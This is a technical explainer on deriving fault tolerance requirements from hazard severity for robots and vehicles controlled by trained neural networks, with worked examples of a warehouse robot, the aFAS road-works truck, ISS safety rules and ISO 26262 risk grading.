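# Setting fault tolerance requirements by hazard severity for machines run by learned controllers

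## Hazards, severity, faults and learned controllers

A fault tolerance requirement sets how many faults a machine must survive without doing harm. Engineers write such requirements for spacecraft, aircraft, cars and industrial robots, and they commonly require tolerance of more faults where the possible harm is worse. In a driverless car with electronic steering, for example, a trained neural network uses data from cameras and other sensors to output a desired steering angle, and a control unit drives two electric motors that push the steering rack left or right. One motor can burn out, or the control unit can lose power. The network can also output the wrong angle on a road unlike any in its training data, even when every part of the car is working. Engineers must decide how many of these events the car has to survive without hitting someone, and whether the network's mistake counts as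 one of them.

### Hazards and severity

The analysis starts from undesirable events, which are outcomes that the design must prevent, such as the car striking a pedestrian. A hazard is a condition that makes such an event possible. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a NASA guide to flight computers and their networks, defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that could have adverse consequences for the system or the crew. For example, a car moving at 50 km/h with no working steering is a hazard. On an empty test track it may roll into the grass and hurt nobody, but on a high street it could hit a pedestrian.

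Severity classes sort undesirable events by how bad they are. A common scheme has four bands, shown here with examples for a driverless car: catastrophic (killing a pedestrian), critical (a crash that breaks a passenger's leg), marginal (a hard stop that bruises someone) and negligible (a scraped wheel rim). Industries differ in where they draw the boundaries and in what they count as harm. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, counts only injury and damage to health, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), also count damage to the environment and to property, which would include a car flattening an empty bus shelter.

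A severity class covers only part of risk because it leaves out how often harm occurs. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of both the frequency and the severity of harm, which puts a rare reactor meltdown and a much more frequent car crash on one scale. They call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on context, and differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. Engineers disagree about whether a fault tolerance requirement should account for frequency.

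### Faults, errors and failures

The usual technical definitions of fault, error and failure grew out of the work of a joint committee of computing societies formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refined them. It describes a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service. Suppose a memory chip in the steering control unit has one bit stuck at 1. The stuck bit is a fault, which stays dormant until a program uses that address. When a program stores the desired steering angle there, the stored number is wrong, which is an error. If the motors then turn the wheels to the wrong angle, the steering has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the number before anything reads it.

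Whether an event is called a failure or a fault also depends on which level of the system an engineer is considering. A motor that stops turning has failed, but in the steering system that failure is a fault, and a second motor may compensate for it.

Identifying a failure requires a standard of correct service. Hodson and colleagues use an agreed specification, so a component has failed when its behavior differs from that specification. Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the function badly, which matters a good deal for a neural network.

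Faults also differ in origin. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. Ron Bell, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, explains in the ILO Encyclopaedia that random failures happen because parts wear out, and systematic failures because people make mistakes in specifications and designs.

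Duplicating a part helps against wear. If each of two steering motors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning out in a given year, and they burn out independently, the chance of losing both in that year is 1 in 100 million. The second motor doesn't help if both have the same design mistake, such as one that stops them below minus 20 degrees, because a cold enough night will stop both.

Identical software has the same weakness. In *HR-31*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, NASA warns that every copy of a program can encounter the same unexpected condition at once, such as a division by zero, so that the backup computer fails with the primary. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels. NASA therefore holds hardware and software to the same requirement, and asks designers to consider software that does the wrong thing as well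 as software that stops. Hodson and colleagues write mainly about physical faults such as wear and radiation damage, and analyze shared design defects separately. Counting failed boxes alone may reveal very little about mistakes in the code that all the boxes run.

### The fault tolerance number

The fault tolerance number, N, is how many independent faults the system must survive without the undesirable event occurring. With N = 0, a single fault could cause the event. With N = 1, the system must prevent the event after any one fault, and with N = 2, after any two. NASA requires at least N = 1 for catastrophic events in crewed spacecraft, and the design and safety analysis of each vehicle determines whether N must be higher.

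The fault tolerance number, N, depends on what one counts. Hodson and colleagues count failed components, and their rules keep designers from overstating N. A component is a whole computer, network switch or power bus, and a designer may not redefine it as a single chip. Unless NASA agrees otherwise, the designer may not assume that a failed computer stops sending commands, since it may send wrong ones instead, or that failures happen one at a time. A bit flipped by radiation does not count as one of the N failures, because radiation is a normal part of space. A spacecraft with N = 1 must therefore still tolerate a bit flip after one computer has failed. Emergency equipment, such as a launch abort system, does not count towards N.

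They pair the count with a minimum probability that the system completes the mission. The count prevents a designer from arguing that some part is too reliable to fail. Meeting the minimum probability can require more redundancy than the count alone would.

Stolte and colleagues supply a notation that makes the claim behind N exact. Let *f* be a combination of faults present at the same time. Then

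- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if the system is in a safe state and no longer performs its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

In these terms, a machine has fault tolerance N when *o(f)* ≥ 0 for every combination of N faults or fewer. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with N. A machine with 100 distinct possible faults has 100 cases to check for N = 1, and N = 2 adds 4,950 pairs. Missing one combination is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system, and Stolte and colleagues call knowing all the combinations "challenging to say the least".

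A safe state is a condition that the machine can reach and hold, and in which the undesirable event cannot occur. Stolte and colleagues use a looser test, the absence of unreasonable risk. A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by going to its safe state. In a lift, for example, an electric current holds the brake open against a spring, so if the power fails, the spring closes the brake and stops the cabin. A fail-operational machine keeps doing its job after a fault, as a laptop does when the mains power fails and the battery takes over. Stolte and colleagues place fail-degraded systems between the two. These keep working, but below normal performance, and their example is a car engine in limp-home mode. Other writers classify these systems as fail-operational.

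The behaviour a machine needs after a fault depends on whether it can reach a safe state. A robot arm that is holding nothing heavy can often just stop, but a car on a motorway cannot switch off its steering, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. Stolte and colleagues illustrate the behaviours with the two-motor steering system. When motor A develops a fault, it drops to zero torque, so the motor itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full steering torque alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of the torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. They also caution against assuming that a car stopped at the roadside is safe, because depending on the traffic it may still pose more risk than society accepts.

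### What a learned controller is

A learned controller is software that has been trained on data to turn sensor readings into actuator commands, rather than programmed by hand to do so. Actuators are the parts that act on the world, such as motors, brakes and grippers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use machine learning, describes the loop in which this software runs. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings. A model turns the measurements into an internal representation and selects an action, a controller computes the commands, and the actuators apply them to the body. Sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. Trained networks may handle one or several of these steps. In some recent robots, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into the robot's movements.

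Training adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce a measure of its errors on example data. A controller is frozen if its parameters no longer change once it is in service. It still responds differently to different scenes, but its mapping from inputs to outputs stays the same.

When a programmer writes a rule to brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, a colleague can read that line of code, check it against a requirement and test it at 19 and 21 metres. A trained network contains no such line, and the National Academies report that the established techniques against design mistakes in software are generally incompatible with machine learning because they assume there is a specification. They also report that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

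Learned controllers can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies write that engineers cannot trust a learned model outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard to define because a camera image has so many pixels that every image lies far from every other. It is also difficult, with existing methods, to tell whether the training data covered a new image. Even a change too slight to see can cause an error. In one well-known case, such a change made the image classifier AlexNet label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

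The National Academies describe a 5 per cent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of picture labelling, whereas safety engineers work with critical subsystems whose failure rates are below one in a billion. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because one counts mistakes per picture and the other describes a whole subsystem, and because a car's cameras record the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But they differ by a factor of 50 million, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close the gap through statistical learning alone.

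Copies of a controller share these weaknesses because every machine in a fleet that runs one frozen controller uses the same parameters. If a network outputs the wrong steering angle for an image, a second computer in the same car running the same network on the same image will normally output the same wrong angle.

Whether the network's mistake counts as a fault depends on the definition. Stolte and colleagues take theirs from ISO 26262, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. A network that runs exactly as its developers released it is in its normal condition, so on a strict reading its mistake is not a fault. Avižienis and colleagues also include faults that developers introduce before the system enters service. On that reading, a gap in the training data is a systematic fault, present in every copy until someone retrains the network. The wider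 definition fits the danger better, but such a fault is harder for an engineer to handle than an ordinary software bug because nobody can point to the faulty line or list the inputs that trigger it.

Counting faults requires finding the cause of each failure, which is hard even after the fact. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may not have suited that cup, or the movement may have come too late.

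### Machines now in use or development

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in machines of this type, lists service and industrial robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. An automated car's actuators are its steering, brakes and propulsion, which can drive a vehicle weighing a tonne or more into a pedestrian or stop it suddenly in front of following traffic. A robot's joints and grippers can strike a person or trap a hand against a table. For robots that share a workspace with people, the specification ISO/TS 15066 tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. A drone can cut someone with its rotors or fall on them.

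The severity of the worst outcome depends on actuator authority, meaning the range, speed and force of the commands that an actuator will accept from the controller. The same mistake by the same network can break someone's bone if the network controls a fast, strong robot arm, but not if it controls a slow, weak one.

### The positions in dispute

Some engineers set the number of faults a machine must tolerate by severity alone, much as NASA sets a minimum of N = 1 for catastrophic events. Others grade the requirement by risk, which also takes in probability, and express it as an integrity level, which specifies how dependable a safety function must be. Many would not rely on the learned controller for safety at all and would add a guard, an independent and usually conventional device that can limit, block or replace the controller's commands. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety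 and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) treats that arrangement separately from one in which the AI is itself part of the safety function. Critics of counting faults would rather have engineers control hazards directly, since a car with no faults can still hit someone, and NASA itself warns that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of its rule. Other engineers object to any requirement that stays fixed while the machine changes, and argue that it must be worked out again if retraining alters what the controller does.

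## Deriving a requirement for each event and each actuator

After engineers choose a value of N for each severity class, they turn these values into requirements for particular motors, brakes and grippers. The result is an assignment, a table that lists the severity class and fault tolerance number for each pair of undesirable event and actuator. One actuator can appear several times with different numbers, because a motor that will not start and a motor that starts at the wrong moment do different kinds of harm.

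### The seven steps

1. List the undesirable events.
2. Put each event in a severity class.
3. Set N for each class.
4. List the ways in which each actuator can fail. It may not act when needed, act when not needed, act by the wrong amount, or act for too long.
5. Link each of these failure modes to the events it can cause.
6. Give each failure mode the largest N among those events.
7. Check that no combination of N or fewer faults can produce the event.

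Waymo's (2020) description of the safety methods behind its driverless taxis includes three established techniques that cover most of this work. Hazard analysis produces the ranked list of events. Design failure mode and effects analysis traces the consequences of a failed part, as in steps 4 to 6. Fault tree analysis works back from the accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, as in step 7.

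Control engineers often write the failure modes in step 4 as a formula. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, a survey of 172 publications on vehicles that compensate for a failed actuator, gives it in this form:

*delivered* = ε × *commanded* + *offset*

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how effective the actuator still is. A healthy actuator has ε = 1 and an offset of 0. If both are 0, the actuator does nothing. A nonzero offset makes it act without a command. With ε = 0.5, its response to every command is halved. With ε = 0 and a constant nonzero offset, the actuator sticks at one value, even after the need has passed.

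The formula compares an actuator's output with the controller's command, so it does not cover a wrong command. If a trained network commands a healthy motor to start while someone is standing in front of it, ε is 1 and the offset is 0, but the motor still hits the person. Step 4 therefore has to define failure modes by comparing the actuator's movement with what the situation required.

### A warehouse robot

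The robot in this example is invented, and so are its severity classes and values of N. It weighs 200 kg, travels at up to 2 m/s and carries crates around a warehouse. A trained network commands a drive, a brake, an arm and a gripper. The safety team lists three undesirable events:

- striking a person, which is catastrophic (N = 2);
- dropping a load, which is critical (N = 1);
- blocking an aisle, which is marginal (N = 0).

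The gripper's padded jaws are too weak to hurt a hand. Steps 4 to 6 then give the table below, where each entry shows the worst event and its N.

| Failure mode | Drive | Brake | Arm | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not act when needed | Blocks an aisle: 0 | Strikes a person: 2 | Blocks an aisle: 0 | Drops a load: 1 |
| Acts when not needed | Strikes a person: 2 | Drops a load: 1 | Strikes a person: 2 | Blocks an aisle: 0 |
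| Acts by the wrong amount | Strikes a person: 2 | Strikes a person: 2 | Strikes a person: 2 | Drops a load: 1 |
| Acts for too long | Strikes a person: 2 | Blocks an aisle: 0 | Strikes a person: 2 | Blocks an aisle: 0 |

If the drive fails to move, the robot sits in the aisle until someone pushes it away, so the team accepts that a single fault can cause this. If the drive moves without a command, the robot can run someone over, so the team requires that no two faults together can cause that. If the team wrote one requirement for "drive failure", it would either pay for redundancy that only keeps the aisle clear or leave people with too little protection.

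For the brake, the dangerous direction is the opposite one, because a brake that does not engage lets the robot hit someone. If the brake engages for no reason, the robot blocks the aisle, and at 2 m/s the sudden stop can also throw a crate off the arm. Blocking the aisle alone would need only N = 0, but the falling crate raises the entry to N = 1 under step 6.

These entries hold for one building. If the aisle were the only way out in a fire, a robot that blocked it could trap people inside. The team would then have to move that event into the catastrophic class and change every 0 in the table to a 2.

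### Checking combinations of faults

Step 7 uses minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of faults that causes the event, and it is minimal if removing any one of those faults would prevent the event. A machine meets N = 2 when every minimal cut set contains at least three faults.

The robot as described fails this check because one computer runs the network that commands both the drive and the brake. A fault in that computer can start the motor and hold the brake open at the same time. This single fault is a complete cut set, so the robot has N = 0 against striking a person. The table doesn't show the problem because it lists the drive and the brake separately.

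Suppose the designer adds two laser scanners. Each can cut the motor's power and apply the brake when someone comes close, without going through the network's computer. An unintended start now injures someone only if the computer and both scanners fail. But the robot still has only one brake, and cutting the power leaves 200 kg rolling. If the brake has jammed open when a person steps out in front of the robot, the robot hits them after a single fault. To reach N = 2, the robot needs three separate ways to stop as well as three separate ways to detect the person.

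The parts also have to fail separately. If both scanners sit on one bracket, a pallet that knocks the bracket sideways blinds them both. The bracket and the computer then form a cut set of two, so N drops to 1 even though the robot still has two working scanners.

The count also depends on whether a wrong command from the network is treated as a fault. A network will sometimes misread a scene while all its hardware works, so an engineer could leave its mistakes out of N, as Hodson and colleagues do with bit flips from radiation. The robot must then survive two faults in addition to the wrong command, so it needs three independent devices, instead of two, that can block the command.

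### Preventing movement makes failure to move more likely

Three blocking devices in series work like three switches on one wire, where the motor runs only if all three let current through. Suppose the devices fail independently, and each has a 0.01 probability of sticking closed, so it cannot block anything, and a 0.01 probability of sticking open, so it blocks everything.

A wrong command reaches the motor only if all three devices stick closed, which has a probability of 0.01³, or 0.000001. The motor fails to run when needed if any of them sticks open, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. With one device, both probabilities would be 1 per cent. The two extra devices make unwanted movement 10,000 times less likely and failure to move about three times more likely.

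| Arrangement | Unwanted action after a wrong command | Failure to act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three in series | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Three in parallel | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The same trade-off holds for fault counts. Suppose a machine has *n* devices and acts when at least *k* of them let it. Unwanted action then requires *k* devices to stick closed, so the machine survives *k* − 1 such faults. Failure to act requires *n* − *k* + 1 devices to stick open, so it survives *n* − *k* of those. The two numbers always add up to *n* − 1. A designer who wants a tolerance of *N*₁ against unwanted action and *N*₂ against failure to act therefore needs

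*n* = *N*₁ + *N*₂ + 1

devices. The warehouse drive needs N = 2 against moving unbidden and N = 0 against failing to move, so three devices in series are enough. If a stationary robot could also kill someone, the designer would need five devices, any three of which must agree. The circuit that combines their votes can fail as well, so it also belongs in the cut sets.

### Limiting the speed

The robot needs all this hardware because a collision with it is catastrophic. A designer could instead make the collision less severe by slowing the robot. At 2 m/s the 200 kg robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 200 × 2², or 400 J, but at 0.3 m/s it has 9 J. Suppose the safety team decides that a 9 J bump from a padded front can bruise a shin at worst, and moves the collision to the marginal class. The drive's three entries of N = 2 and the brake's two then fall to 0.

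The strict requirement now applies to whatever limits the speed. If the limiter fails, the network can again drive the robot into someone at 2 m/s, so the failure mode "limiter allows more than 0.3 m/s" requires N = 2. The limiter is much easier to verify than the network's behaviour because it enforces one number, which a tester can check with a tape measure and a stopwatch. The designer could also choose a motor and gears that cannot drive the robot faster than that, so that the limit does not depend on electronics.

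With the speed limit, the robot would take 200 seconds instead of 30 to travel down a 60 m aisle. A slow robot that keeps pushing can still crush someone against a shelf, so the designer has to limit the drive's force too. The arm still needs N = 2, because it can swing just as hard when the robot is driving slowly.

### A driverless road-works truck

Engineers in Germany used a similar limit on a real vehicle, a protective truck that follows maintenance crews along the hard shoulder of a motorway. The aFAS project aimed to run the truck at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board or supervising it. Companies normally keep their hazard analyses confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains the project's full analysis.

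They followed ISO 26262, which combines severity with how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid the harm. This gives an integrity level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, or a rating of QM where ordinary quality management is enough.

One of the team's early safety goals was that the truck must not cross the hard shoulder markings. This goal gave a high rating to everything involved in keeping to the lane, including the sensors, the control software and the actuators. The team then separated large steering errors from small ones. If the steering turns as far as it can, the truck swings across the motorway in an arc towards the guardrail on the far side, and other drivers can hardly avoid it. If the steering angle can't exceed a small limit, the truck drifts sideways at about 0.4 m/s. At that rate it takes more than nine seconds to cross a 3.75 m lane, so drivers behind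 it have time to brake or steer around it.

They rated the large error ASIL D and the small one ASIL B. The limit on the steering angle took over lane keeping's previous ASIL D rating, and lane keeping fell to ASIL B. These ratings apply to functions, so they would be the same for handwritten and trained software. The change is especially useful for a learned controller because neural networks are well suited to interpreting sensor data about lane markings, while enforcing a maximum angle only requires comparing two numbers.

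The steering limit lowered the rating because it gave other drivers more chance to avoid hitting the drifting truck, whereas the warehouse robot's speed limit reduced the harm done in a collision. A car that runs into the truck at motorway speed still crashes just as hard, and Stolte and colleagues left that collision in the highest severity class. Under a rule based on severity alone, limiting the steering angle would not have reduced the requirement for lane keeping.

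Their table also shows how much a single actuator's rating depends on what the truck is doing. In Safe Halt mode the truck stops and stays put, while in manual mode a person drives it to the site at up to 90 km/h.

| Failure | Mode | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering exceeds its limit | Following the crew | ASIL D |
| Truck leaves the hard shoulder within the steering limit | Following the crew | ASIL B |
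| Truck does not react to an obstacle | Following the crew | QM |
| Truck does not stop | Safe Halt | ASIL B |
| Truck brakes as hard as it can for no reason | Safe Halt | No hazard |
| Brakes lock the wheels for no reason | Manual | ASIL D |

In Safe Halt, sudden braking does no harm, but a failure to stop can put the truck in front of moving traffic. On the manual drive to the site, sudden braking is one of the most dangerous things the truck can do. The control software that runs the truck on the hard shoulder also has access to the brakes during manual driving, so the team had to include manual driving in the analysis. The brakes therefore have to meet the ASIL D rating that manual driving requires, even though automated operation alone would not require it.

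The QM rating for obstacles is the most debatable entry. In the scenario, a person stands between the truck and a stopped car. The team expected severe but not fatal injuries, judged the situation rare, and assumed the person could easily step aside from such a slow vehicle. That assumption fails for someone lying injured on the hard shoulder.

The team relied entirely on expert judgement to assess severity and people's ability to avoid harm. The experts found it hard to cover everything even for a vehicle with so few functions, and one of the goals for the anti-lock brakes appeared only in a late revision. The team also dropped its plan to let the truck drive around obstacles in the right-hand lane because this proved too difficult for the project's budget. Stolte and colleagues warn that analysts who rely on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios, and they expect that vehicles with more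 functions will need better methods and tools.

### Twenty safety goals for steering, brakes and drive

Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer had already derived a more general set of goals in their 2016 paper, *Safety Goals and Functional Safety Requirements for Actuation Systems of Automated Vehicles*. Their model was MOBILE, an experimental car with steering, drive and electric brakes at all four wheels. They used STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

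In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the system needs it and does not get it;
- the system gets it and does not need it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

This list covers timing more fully than the one used for the warehouse robot, but it lacks that list's separate entry for acting by the wrong amount.

The analysis covered ten control actions, such as engaging a brake, applying drive torque, changing the steering angle and holding the steering angle. It set two safety goals for each action, 20 in total. For the brake, the first goal is that the controller must engage it when required, and the second is that the controller must engage it only when required. These goals also cover timing errors, because a brake that engages too late violates the first and a brake that stays on too long violates the second.

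Stolte and colleagues gave none of the 20 goals an ASIL rating, because the rating depends on what the car does and where it drives. An engineer can therefore use their result to see which failures to grade, but has to grade them for each vehicle. They also say they cannot easily confirm that the list is complete, because they lack similar analyses to compare it with.

Their derivation also assumes that the path the car is trying to follow is correct, in keeping with ISO 26262's practice of analyzing one system at a time. When a trained network chooses the path, the derivation leaves out the part of the car that is hardest to check. The steering, brakes and drive could meet all 20 goals while following the network's path into a pedestrian. The researchers acknowledge that an analysis of a whole automated car would have to include the choice of path.

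For the road-works truck's brakes, the project had one goal to ensure that they work when required and another to prevent unwanted braking. For steering, it had only the second of these usual goals, preventing unwanted steering, because the truck moves so slowly that it can stop if the steering does not respond.

This works because the truck is slow. In Safe Halt it brakes at 4 m/s², so from 12 km/h it stops in less than a second and travels about 1.4 m. A car braking at the same rate from 100 km/h would need almost seven seconds and 96 m, which is far enough to leave the road on a bend, so it has to keep steering while it stops. Stolte and colleagues therefore say that stopping is not a suitable response for faster vehicles.

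Waymo specified redundant steering and braking actuators for its driverless cars because it considered the failure rates of the available single systems too high. A human driver can still turn the wheel or press the pedal when the power assistance fails, but a driverless car has nobody to do so. The car must therefore detect a failure in part of its steering or brakes and keep enough control to reach a safe stop. This requires at least N = 1 for "steering does not act when needed", whereas N = 0 could be acceptable for the slow truck.

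### Steering with the brakes

A second steering motor adds cost, weight and bulk, so engineers also look for ways to steer with the actuators a car already has. If a car brakes its left wheels harder than its right, it turns left. This technique, differential braking, lets the brakes stand in for the steering. Engineers call this functional redundancy, because different kinds of parts can perform the same function.

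Another, less direct method is to brake or drive one front wheel. This produces a force that can twist the wheels about their steering axis, so the car steers without help from the steering motor. Stolte notes that this works only with suitable suspension geometry. The method suits failures in which the steering motor stops producing torque and the wheels can turn freely. If the steering has jammed at an angle, the brakes cannot turn the wheels and must instead counteract the pull of the jammed wheels to keep the car straight.

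When the brakes can take over, a steering failure no longer causes a crash on its own. The smallest cut set grows from the steering failure alone to the steering failure plus a failure of differential braking, so the car goes from N = 0 to N = 1 without a second steering motor. Stolte and colleagues conclude that the steering system, which would normally have to be fail-operational, may be fail-safe instead if the designer can prove that the other actuators will compensate for its failures in every case.

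Part of the steering requirement then moves to the brakes, which must be able to slow each wheel separately after the steering has failed. The car still needs those brakes to stop, so a brake fault at that point can disable both steering and stopping. The designer must therefore recheck every cut set that includes a brake. If the steering and the brakes share a power supply, losing it disables both, and N is 0 again. Even working brakes can't replace the steering if the tyres lack grip, because each tyre has a limited amount of force to divide between slowing the car and turning it.

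There is extensive research on these methods, but it covers some failures much more than others. Stolte found 66 publications on a drive or brake that delivers no torque, 15 on a constant unwanted torque, and only six on a wheel that locks or spins. Most of the work on these two actuators therefore covers failure to act, although unwanted action needed the stricter requirement for the warehouse drive. For steering, 35 publications cover wheels fixed at one angle and 23 cover wheels that turn freely.

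Most of the publications report only simulations. Stolte calls for more tests in real vehicles and asks researchers to find the conditions under which their methods fail. Without knowing those conditions, an engineer may know that differential braking worked in a particular lane change but can't show that it will work in every case, as they must to relax the steering requirement.

### Working below normal performance

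A car that steers with its brakes will usually steer less well than before. Such a car is fail-degraded if it can still drive safely. To define the category exactly, Stolte and colleagues add two quantities to their notation for a combination of faults *f*. The nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, is the performance expected of a system without faults, and *p*ₐ(*f*) is the performance still available with the faults present. In both of the following cases *o(f)* = 1, so the system is safe and still working:

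- the system is fail-operational if *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ;
- the system is fail-degraded if *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ.

The software that plans the car's path can carry on as before if the steering is fail-operational, but it may have to slow the car or avoid sharp turns if the steering is fail-degraded. A network trained only on a car without faults may go on commanding turns that the damaged steering can't deliver, so it needs information about the fault or a limit on its commands.

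A requirement for a fail-degraded system therefore needs a level of performance as well as a value of N. "The car must survive one steering fault" doesn't specify what the car must still be able to do after the fault. An engineer can test a requirement such as "After any one steering fault, the car must still be able to change lanes at 50 km/h."

In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate what a damaged car can still do. They simulated 20,000 lane changes by MOBILE on road segments measured in Braunschweig, with random faults that limited the steering, drive and brakes. They trained a neural network on these simulations to predict how far the car would stray from its planned path. The network outputs a range, which they adjusted so that it should contain the true deviation in a chosen share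 of cases, such as 95 or 99 per cent.

In one example, a car travelling at 50 km/h finds a stopped vehicle in its lane and can either stop or change lanes. The lane is 2.78 m wide at its narrowest point and the car is 1.96 m wide, which leaves 0.41 m on each side. A fault restricts how far and how fast the front right wheel can steer. In a lane change with accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the simulated car strayed by 0.19 m. The 95 per cent prediction was a deviation of up to 0.24 m, which would allow the lane change, but the 99 per cent prediction was up to 0.53 m, which would rule it out. With accelerations of up to 2 m/s², the 99 per cent figure was 0.27 m, so the car could change lanes.

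The manoeuvres available to a degraded car thus depend partly on how cautious its designers are. A stricter probability requirement prevents more of the dangerous lane changes, but it also rules out some safe ones, and the car may then have to stop in its lane behind the obstacle.

On simulated cases that the researchers held back for testing, the 99 per cent range contained the true value 99.14 per cent of the time, but individual predictions can still be too optimistic. With a different steering fault, at 2 m/s², the predicted upper limit was 0.18 m, but the car strayed 0.27 m, while staying in its lane. Schubert and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee is useful only if the data represent the real car, which would require measurements from real driving. The method also assumes that the car has correctly identified its own fault.

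The predictor is also a trained network, so an assignment that relies on it needs an entry for its mistakes. If it wrongly permits a lane change, the damaged car can leave its lane and hit another vehicle. The failure mode "predictor permits a manoeuvre that the car cannot complete" is therefore assigned the same N as that collision.

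## Severity alone, or severity weighed by probability

The warehouse robot team set N by severity alone. Because the robot could kill someone, its drive had to survive two faults, however rarely its parts broke down. NASA does the same for equipment on the International Space Station. Under the standards for cars and factory machines, the requirement also depends on how often people are in danger and whether they can get out of the way. The rules for large aircraft combine a fault count with a limit on probability. A learned controller makes it harder to choose between these approaches, because engineers rarely know how often it will make a dangerous mistake.

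### The space station rule

NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) applies to all equipment flown to, used on or stored on the station. It sets the number of failures the equipment must survive according to how severe the resulting harm could be.

| Class | Examples of harm | Failures to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or disabling injury; loss of the station or of a vehicle that carries crew | 2 |
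| Critical | An injury that needs treatment by a second crew member; loss of a docking port | 1 |
| Marginal | A bruise or a superficial burn | No set number |

Operator errors count as failures, so two equipment failures, two operator errors or one of each must not cause a catastrophic event. To show this, a supplier must provide three controls against each catastrophic hazard and two against each critical one. No single credible failure, event or environment may disable more than one control. For example, a heater that could start a fire might have three switches in its power line, each with its own temperature sensor.

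This treatment of operators suggests a way to count a learned controller's mistakes. If a network replaces the astronaut who moves a robot arm, its wrong command can count as the operator error, and the equipment must then survive that command and one further failure. Counting the two errors equally is lenient, because an astronaut who makes a mistake will probably notice and stop, whereas a network with frozen weights may repeat the command for as long as its input stays the same.

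A fixed count is attractive mainly because engineers can apply it without knowing failure rates. A new type of valve has no service record, so nobody knows whether it will stick once in 10,000 hours or once in a million. But engineers can usually work out what happens if it sticks, and a reviewer can count the valves on a drawing.

A fixed count is also hard to argue down. A manager who wants to save weight can press for a more optimistic failure rate, and it may take years of operation to prove that estimate wrong, but a reviewer can easily check whether a design has three valves or only two.

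The station rule still depends partly on probability. Only "credible" failures count, so someone has to decide which failures are too unlikely to consider. Some parts also can't have a backup. A pressure tank has only one wall, so its designer makes the wall much stronger than the expected load requires and inspects it closely. NASA calls this "design for minimum risk" and can accept it as equivalent to surviving one or two failures. NASA treats a moving mechanism as equivalent to surviving two failures only if it has few moving parts and is not very sensitive to its environment. It does not treat one type of quick-release pin this way because such pins have often failed.

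A neural network would struggle to meet these conditions because its output depends heavily on its surroundings. In its software guidance, NASA does not accept design for minimum risk as a control for failures that affect every copy of a program at once. Careful development can support a request for an exception, but it doesn't count as failure tolerance. A spacecraft is considered failure tolerant if it can recover before the harm occurs, for instance by restarting its computer. Restarting may not correct a network's mistake, because the network will process the same scene again and may issue the same command.

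### The case for weighing probability

A fault count treats all failures as equally likely. Suppose one machine has three brakes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and another has two, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the brakes fail independently, the first machine loses all its brakes 1 time in a million and the second 1 time in 100 million. The second machine is 100 times less likely to lose all its brakes, even though it tolerates only one failure (N = 1) and the first tolerates two (N = 2).

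Extra redundancy can also make the whole system less safe because it adds complexity and uses mass and power, as NASA (2023) warns in its technical standard for crewed spacecraft. For example, a third valve adds joints that can leak, and a thicker heat shield might be a better use of the weight.

A count based on severity also leaves out how often people are at risk. A robot arm could kill someone in a locked factory cell that a technician enters once a month, or in a nursing home where residents are near it every day. Severity alone gives the arm the same N in both places. If the owner can afford only one extra safety device, it will probably save more lives in the nursing home.

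### Grading cars and machines by risk

ISO 26262, the car standard, rates each hazardous situation in three ways:

- severity, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive;
- exposure, from E1 for very rare situations to E4 for those that take up more than a tenth of operating time;
- controllability, from C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could.

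The standard lists the ASIL in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total means QM, or ordinary quality management.

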